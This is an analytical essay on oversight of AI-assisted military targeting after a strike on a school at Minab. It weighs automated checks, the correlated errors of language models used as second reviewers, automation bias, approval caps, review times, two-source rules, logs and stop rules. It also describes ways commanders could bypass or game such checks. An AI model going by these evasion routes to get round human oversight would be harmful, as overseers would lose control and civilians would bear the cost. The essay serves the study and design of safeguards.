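Maven still doesn't select or remove targets by itself, Pentagon officials told Bloomberg, and it can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that the database lists as a naval facility, someone has to get the entry changed. Otherwise the same wrong entry can go into the next target list, or into another system that lacks Maven's checks. The correction from the analyst who noticed the change at Minab in 2019 never reached the database.

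This limit makes sense because a program that could rewrite the database might remove real targets or change a school's correct label to a wrong one, and every system that draws on the database would then repeat the error. It would be safer for a flag to put the target on hold and send a correction request to the agency that owns the entry. The agency would need enough staff to answer these requests, or a backlog would form.

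### The case for letting software replace some human checks

Some American officers have proposed going further and using software to reduce human checking. Beckett suggests that AI might even abolish vetting, on the expectation that advanced sensors and AI could identify more targets than people can, and faster. Crifasi, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that AI could also remove errors that people introduce during vetting. Both have a point, since a program applies the same rule to every file throughout a night shift.

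Beckett's evidence includes a 2018 program that classified 2,420 radar images with 99.55 percent accuracy, making about 11 mistakes. This is impressive image recognition, but vetting also requires checking whether the intelligence about the object is true. A program could recognise a building in every picture and still accept a ten-year-old report about who works there.

Beckett wanted the military to check such claims in exercises before using the software more widely. In the proposed tests, people would take part in every decision during low-risk operations, only supervise in medium-risk ones, and have no role in high-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means danger to American forces, because it would make little sense to remove people as the danger to civilians grew. Beckett also wrote that humans should always make the decision to use lethal force.

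Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, who worked at the US Army War College, propose a more careful design in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They had in mind a large conventional war in which AI might find thousands of possible targets faster than analysts could inspect them. A small program with fixed rules, the controller, decides which stages a person must verify for each target.

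The controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100. One is the AI's confidence in its identification, and the other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. Nine rules combine them into three levels of human involvement:

- Maximum: a person verifies the result of every stage.
- Moderate: a person inspects the AI's work only if its confidence, or its estimate of the danger to civilians and friendly troops, fails to meet a strict threshold.
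- Minimum: software handles everything up to the final approval.

A person always makes the final decision to attack. Human involvement is greatest when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and least when both are high.

The design uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories, so that a tiny change in confidence doesn't suddenly remove a check. In an example from the paper, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule scores 0 if it calls for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If the four rules gave 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the weighted average would be 0.5, which means moderate involvement. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and above 0.75 means maximum.

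Lowrance and colleagues left experiments to future work, so their paper has no data on how much time the controller would save or how many mistakes it would let through.

The confidence score is the weakest part of the design. Even if the scores were accurate, 1,000 targets at 95 percent confidence would include about 50 mistakes. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that image classifiers make errors when new pictures differ from their training data, such as when a program trained on summer pictures is shown winter ones. A classifier can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. The score covers only what an object is identified as. The school at Minab was on the target list because of an old database label, and if a program treated that label as certain, the controller could have let the school pass the check.

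The dial has some merit because it makes the commander choose a level of risk openly. If the software logged each setting, investigators could later see who had accepted that risk. Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to choose a low tolerance in crowded cities and a higher one in open terrain, or when their troops are about to be overrun. But a commander with a long queue would be tempted to turn the dial up, and most of the added risk might fall on civilians.

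With minimum human involvement, the officer who gives final approval is the only person checking the target. To keep that officer from becoming a bottleneck, Lowrance and colleagues suggest letting officers at several levels approve attacks and letting busy teams pass targets to less busy ones. Like delegation in the war against ISIS, this would add approvers without giving anyone more evidence.

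### Two checks that miss the same errors

Advocates of automated checks can reasonably argue that software only has to catch some of the mistakes that people miss. How much it helps depends on whether it misses the same ones:

share of errors that both checks miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of false positives. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10 percent of the false positives that got past the first, so together they miss 1 percent. If the second instead misses 80 percent of those that got past the first, together they miss 8 percent.

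A command could not spot this problem by testing the second check alone. In the bad case, the second check misses eight of the ten errors that got past the first, but only two of the 90 that the first caught, so it still catches 90 percent overall. A much weaker check that caught only half of all errors, but did so independently of the first, would leave five false positives instead of eight. Double reading of mammograms likewise works best when the second radiologist's mistakes fall on different scans from the first's.

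Checks that share a database can make almost all the same errors. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes an example from a study that compared two public catalogues of satellites. Two programs with different programming languages and data structures counted discrepancies between the catalogues. They agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong.

The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue recorded as still in orbit and the other did not. Both programs reported 932, and the best later figure was 220. Both misread events such as docking because they used the same faulty list of status codes. For example, one catalogue's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ended when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. Both records were correct, but the programs treated them as contradictory.

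Rovai then asked three language models to write independent checks for this count. Of 75 attempts, 72 repeated the wrong figure. When the request included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 attempts still did so. The test covered one dataset and one kind of error, so the failure rate may be very different elsewhere. But the situation closely resembles a target file in which every reviewer starts from the same code for "naval facility". Going back to the catalogue's documentation, rather than recalculating the number, exposed Rovai's error.

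For targeting, then, new evidence probably matters more than a new program. Klare reported that Maven helped identify and rank targets in Iran. It now also helps check them. Using the same system for both is less worrying if the check uses a recent photograph or a public map, because the map's makers did not rely on the Pentagon's target database. The open-source data may therefore be the most valuable change made after Minab.

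### Whether another language model is a second opinion

A command might instead ask a language model from another company to check the first model's work. Recent research suggests that this helps less than it would if the two models made errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

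A model tends to approve another model's mistake when it would make the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same answers.

Adding many more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but incorrect models outvoted correct ones too often.

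*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. If two checks each missed 10 percent of errors and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, they would together miss about 8 percent, almost the same as in the bad case above. At 0.1 to 0.3, they would miss 2 to 4 percent. This comparison is only illustrative, because a forecast is a number, while a target check ends in approval or rejection. Human analysts who read the same folder may also share far more errors than forecasters do.

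The most direct test of a second reviewer, Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), is somewhat more encouraging. It used 30 pieces of AI-written code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. But this pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also excluded some data of doubtful origin and could not verify the rest of the same-model reviews.

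All of these experiments used models older than today's best. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their remaining mistakes may overlap even more. Changing models would not help if both models read the same false label and had no other information.

### Too many flags, or none

Critics can object that flags merely create a second queue. Suppose that, among 1,000 nominations, a check flags 70 of the 100 false positives and 90 of the 900 genuine targets. If each of the 160 flags takes an analyst an extra hour, utilisation of the 100 analysts in the earlier example rises from 83 to 97 percent, a level at which waits grow steeply. If the software instead flagged every file with old imagery, and there were 800 such files, the work would take 150 percent of the analysts' available time.

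A command in that position would probably start ignoring flags. Before the Minab strike, senior officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence to avoid delaying the target lists, according to Reed's summary of CNN's reporting. Another program that produced the same warning would have changed nothing unless it had also stopped the file from moving forward.

Too few flags can also be dangerous, because a reviewer may take the absence of a flag as a sign that the target is sound. Suppose that without the software, the analysts catch 80 percent of the 100 false positives and miss 20. With the software, they reject all 70 that it flags. If they check the other 30 as carefully as before, and those are no harder to catch, they miss only six. But in the Nottingham experiment on mammograms, readers' catch rate on cancers that the software had not marked fell from 71 to 39 percent. With a proportional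 fall here, the analysts would miss 17 false positives, so the software would prevent three wrongful approvals instead of 14. If their catch rate on unflagged files fell below a third, they would approve more false positives with the software than without it.

Having analysts record their own judgment first might reduce this effect, but it would use up some of the time that the software saves.

### How to test an automated check

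The Pentagon could start by running the current version of Maven on the target list from February 2026, using only data that was available before the war. Analysts would need to count all the flags, not just check whether the school was among them. If Maven flagged the school and 30 other sites, commanders could easily have held those back for a closer look. If it flagged 700 out of 1,000, the flags would have been little more useful than the warnings commanders reportedly bypassed.

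Passing that test would not be enough, because the developers already knew about the school. For example, Rovai built three new checks after finding the misread satellite codes. Two exposed the original misreading, and the third found a catalogue file that the programs had never loaded. But none of them flagged that the first correction had misread two other codes. One check produced a table that showed the discrepancies, though its readers took the table as confirmation that the correction was right.

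A better test would mix known genuine targets with planted errors that the developers had never seen, such as coordinates copied from the wrong report. One group of analysts would review the files without the software, a second would use it, and a third would work without it but get as much extra time as the second group needed to check the software's flags. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether any benefit came from the software or from the extra time.

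The testers should count the errors that both the analysts and the software miss. Out of 100 planted errors, two independent checks that each miss 10 percent would, on average, both miss about one, while the badly overlapping checks in the example would both miss about eight. A single test of this size would usually distinguish the two cases.

The test should continue until a commander approves or rejects each target, under the same pressure to produce targets as in a real campaign. Even if a program flagged every planted error, it would save no lives if commanders overrode the flags to keep the target list on schedule. Exercises like those Beckett proposed would suit this test.

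## Limits on volume and mandatory independent checks

Some proposals would either limit how many targets a command may approve or require checks that it can't skip, which would leave commanders less freedom to reduce checking to gain speed.

### What the rules require now

The main US policy on machines and lethal force, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), largely leaves out the software that nominates targets. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It therefore covers a missile that selects its own target, but generally not a program that recommends a warehouse to an analyst. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the strictest safeguard,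 a review by senior Pentagon leaders before development, applies only to weapons that can select and attack targets without an operator.

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks if a quick rewrite cut testing short or left less room for human judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that leads from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring programs like Maven under the directive.

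Congress may act first, through the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the directive to software for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version would require that people can supervise and stop the systems, and that records are kept of the data and logic behind each target selection, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For testing, the committee's version relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The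 two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January.

None of this legislation deals with the pace or scale of AI-assisted campaigns, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which adds that the US military tends to resist limits on either. The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI also sets no such limits. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of such systems, but it isn't binding. Earlier that year, the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued in an Opinio Juris article, *The 'Need' for Speed*, that decision-support systems were going unregulated and that the speed they offered could harm civilians.

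### Capping approvals

The simplest throughput limit is a maximum number of approved targets per day. The Israeli high command's order of October 2023 set a similar limit, but on the number of civilians put at risk rather than targets, and it lasted only two days.

A daily cap might not have saved the school at Minab. Staff could have stayed within any daily limit on approvals by approving the targets over the weeks before the war. A cap of 300 strikes a day would have spread the first day's 1,000 targets over more than three days, and the teachers would have sent the children home by then. But the missiles would still have hit the school if the naval base had been among the first 300 targets.

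Capping each reviewer's approvals might do more, because it reduces what an officer gains by hurrying. If B., the Israeli officer who described the 20-second checks, had been limited to 12 approvals a day, one for each hour of a long shift, rushing would not have raised his unit's total. Rejecting a doubtful name would not have lowered it either, as long as other names were waiting, because he could have used the approval on one of those. This works only if the cap counts approvals, because under a cap on files read, each rejection would use up one of the 12 places.

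Commanders can get around a cap in several ways. They can count an entire base as one target, in which case the school could have been approved as part of the naval compound. They can move strikes into a category that the cap exempts, as Talon Anvil allegedly did with self-defence. They can also let more people approve targets, whether or not those people know how to vet them. Officers may also treat the maximum as a quota, as Michael Schmitt feared they would with the Israeli limit.

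### Tying nominations to staff

A command could instead limit what enters the queue, by letting its software nominate only as many targets as the reviewers can check:

permitted nominations per day = reviewers × minutes each works per day × permitted utilisation ÷ minutes per target

With the 100 analysts and 10 lawyers of the earlier example, and utilisation held to 80 percent to keep waits short, the analysts could take 960 nominations a day and the lawyers 576. The limit would therefore be 576, or higher if the analysts rejected files before they reached the lawyers. The formula's weak point is its last number, the time allowed for each review. A commander who declares that vetting takes 20 minutes instead of 60 triples the analysts' limit without hiring anyone, so someone outside the command would have to set that time.

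U.S. Bank similarly limited its alerts based on staff numbers and missed thousands of suspicious cases. A command with such a limit would miss real targets too, and some of the fighters it missed would go on to kill people. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command during much of the war against ISIS, says in Schogol's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) that his forces left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. But a limit on nominations need not restrict software that helps analysts read the evidence, some of which will show that a building is full of civilians.

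The alternative to a cap is to add reviewers. If software produces 2,000 nominations a day for 100 analysts who need an hour for each, either halving the nominations or doubling the analysts cuts utilisation from 167 to 83 percent. As in the earlier table, the cap would lead to 20 wrongful approvals a day and the larger staff to 40, but the larger staff would also approve up to 1,800 genuine targets instead of 900. A commander who needs the extra targets will prefer to hire, but new analysts take months to find and train. The command can impose a cap today, so a cap makes most sense until they arrive.

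### Minimum review times

Just Security criticizes the Senate bills for not specifying how much time people need for their involvement to work as a safeguard. A minimum review time would be one answer. Ten minutes per target would have prevented the 20-second checks in Gaza and given B. time to look into who was using a phone. He could still have reviewed 60 files in ten hours.

A minimum review time would not make an officer examine the file. He can open it, answer his email and click "approve" when the timer runs out. The software could stop him from opening ten files at once, but it can't detect whether he is thinking about the one on his screen.

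Even long and close attention can fail. In August 2021 an American strike cell followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that the driver was preparing an ISIS attack, and fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid group, and the crew had mistaken his ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. No plausible minimum review time would have been as long as the eight hours they spent watching him.

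A fixed minimum also wastes time on easy cases, such as a rocket launcher in an empty field, and leaves less for difficult ones. Requiring particular evidence would probably be better. If the software had blocked a fixed site from moving forward until someone had compared a recent image with an old one, the playground at Minab would have been hard to miss. Staff could still confirm the comparison without making it, but a reviewer who has to enter the date of the newest image must at least find one.

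### A second person or a second source

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides a civilian model for a two-person rule. It prohibits anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement for police and border forces where it would be disproportionate. There is little experience with the rule so far. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it along with the Act's other high-risk requirements.

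The nearest counterpart in Gaza was the soldiers' use of facial recognition to confirm who was at home. A second soldier might have caught a false match, but would not have caught the mistake if the database had wrongly listed the man.

As with automated checks, a second reader therefore needs different evidence, or at least needs to judge the same evidence from scratch. The easiest way to evade this check is for the second reader to sign whatever the first has signed, so the software should hide the first answer until the second has been recorded. Armed forces already use a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but that rule is meant to stop one person from acting alone, not to test whether the evidence is right.

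Requiring the extra reading for every file would overload most staffs, so a command could limit it to the riskiest targets, such as family homes, names that came from software alone and sites with old entries. US doctrine already has an optional version, in which outside agencies vet targets that are easy to mischaracterise. Congress or the Pentagon could make this vetting compulsory for such targets. The choice of agency would have mattered at Minab, because the DIA might have repeated its own wrong label, while an imagery analyst at another agency would have had no reason to start from it.

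A two-source rule sets a minimum for the evidence behind each target. Israel had one for Lavender's predictions and reportedly cut the requirement to one source at the start of the war. In Syria, such a rule would have delayed the strikes on two buildings in Tabqa, each of which American officers had identified as an ISIS headquarters from a single report. The rule works only if someone traces each source back to its origin. Otherwise staff can satisfy it on paper by counting one rumour twice, once from the informant and once from an intelligence summary that repeats the informant. They might also count the software's score as a second source when both the score and the first report come from the same phone.

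### People whose job is to object

The Pentagon's civilian harm policy is still formally in place, but its resources have shrunk drastically since early 2025, according to Just Security. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the administration has also sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, although Congress requires it by law. Even at full strength, the policy's civilian harm officers could advise commanders but not stop a strike. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would protect the Pentagon's civilian harm office by law, but doesn't connect the office to the bill's rules on AI.

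An officer with the power to stop a strike might have saved the school at Minab if he had received the file. But the one person left on Central Command's civilian harm team would have needed about 42 twelve-hour shifts to spend half an hour on each of the first day's targets. The power to stop strikes is therefore of little use without enough staff. A commander can also make it ineffective by leaving the post empty, sending the files too late or writing the officer's performance review.

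Commanders can also object on principle, because they answer for the whole operation, including the soldiers who die if a strike doesn't happen. Letting the civilian harm officer put a target on hold would meet part of this objection. Only a more senior commander could release the target, and would have to give written reasons. A commander would still have the final say, but could no longer bypass a warning without leaving a record.

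A red team, a group assigned to argue against a plan, can challenge the interpretation as well as the data. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the Kabul strike, blamed confirmation bias among other failures and recommended having people in the strike cell who would push back. Someone assigned to argue that the driver was an aid worker might have asked where he worked and what he was carrying. The red team needs its own access to imagery and public sources, not just the finished target folder, and it shouldn't report to the officer whose targets it is challenging. Red teams are best suited to target lists prepared in advance, because commanders on a battlefield may have only minutes to hear objections.

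### Records of review

Several Senate bills would require better records. Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require the military to keep detailed, reviewable records of how it selected targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. But Just Security found that the bills specify little about what the records must contain, and that few would require the military to report cases in which people relied too much on the software.

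A useful log would record where each nomination came from, which evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and why any nomination was rejected. After Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death in Iraq, Central Command could have used such a log to determine whether AI had helped pick the target. In Gaza, superiors could have seen which analysts relied on Lavender alone, and the Israeli military could have supported its claim that superiors overruled those analysts.

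Logs can't stop a strike in progress, and they help afterwards only if someone reads them. Reviewers who know that software is timing them can leave files open, and a unit told to show more rejections can turn down targets it never wanted to strike. Tests that use planted errors are harder to game, so the log should include their results. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because most of these records would be classified. The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab eight months after the strike.

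### A compulsory pause after grave harm

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", modelled on the error budgets of software companies. When an online service fails more often than its operator has agreed to allow, engineers stop releasing new versions until they understand the problem. Under Hudson's rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the relevant system in comparable missions. An independent review of the data and approval process would follow, then a public explanation. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has recommended a similar but less automatic approach, with reviews after military action and retesting or suspension of AI systems when doubts arise about their safety, reliability or legality.

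Armed forces do sometimes stop to find out what went wrong. In April 2023, after helicopter crashes had killed 12 American soldiers in about a month, the US Army grounded its aviators until they had completed extra training, except those on critical missions. However, the dead were the Army's own soldiers, and the Army wasn't fighting a major war.

A stop rule would not have saved the children at Minab, but more than 12,000 of the campaign's strikes came later. Maven supported almost all of them, so suspending it for a week after the first day could have delayed roughly 3,000 strikes, including some on launchers that were firing at American forces. Few commanders would accept that delay. A pause limited to fixed sites whose database entries carried a warning would have addressed the suspected cause more directly.

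The military could evade such a rule by disputing the facts that would trigger it. A week after the strike, Trump blamed Iran for it, and Central Command first said there was no indication that AI had played a part in the strike that killed al-Rawi. The pause may never begin if it requires the Pentagon to accept responsibility, but if any report of a massacre is enough, an enemy could halt use of the system with a faked video. An inspector with access to the strike records could check a report within a day or two, making both abuses harder.

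### The case against slowing down

David Deptula, who helped run the air war in Afghanistan in 2001, gives an example of the harm delay can do. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the war, nobody could drop a bomb anywhere in the country without approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command. He says restrictive rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and his associates, and he suggests that people died as a result.

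Nobody knows whether killing Mullah Omar at the start of the war would have ended it. The Taliban fought on after he died in 2013, but losing him at the start could have mattered much more. The example is evidence against sending every decision to one distant general. It is weaker evidence against a cap on the number of targets, since any sensible cap would have had room for a target that important. But a compulsory second review or a ten-minute timer could also lose such a target if he drove off in the meantime.

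Waiting doesn't always lose the target. In the same article, Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, recalls flying over an American convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 as it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he held back because civilians were nearby. The fire wasn't doing much damage, and a gunship better suited to the job arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Waiting would have been much harder to defend if the convoy had been losing soldiers.

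Some officers fear that an enemy without such limits would win. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace human decision-makers, and gave the example of a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement. In a fight between such weapons, a side that stops for a second signature might lose. That worry applies much less to a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. An enemy that skips its checks also wastes missiles on empty or civilian buildings, which hurts it when missiles are scarce.

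The harder problem is finding enough analysts to check targets at scale. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) cites a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If vetting each target took an hour, the work would require 250 analysts on twelve-hour shifts, or 500 under a two-person rule. A large alliance could probably find that many, but a small country might not. Tollast and colleagues recommend delegating more decisions while keeping robust safeguards. A cap set in peacetime could also prove too low during a sudden invasion, when that mistake would be most dangerous.

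Better software could also make a limit obsolete. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening restrictions in time as AI improves. A command could address this by tying its cap to the results of planted-error tests, raising it when reviewers and software together catch more mistakes and lowering it when they catch fewer. Commanders may find reductions harder to accept during a war.

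These objections favour strict limits on fixed sites and on people whom software has named as fighters, with an exemption for launchers, troops under fire and other targets that can't wait. The exemption would need its own check, to prevent the kind of abuse alleged against Talon Anvil. A command could report what share of its strikes used the exemption and have outsiders review a random sample of those strikes within days. If most of the sampled strikes hit buildings that nobody was firing from, the exemption would have made the limits ineffective.
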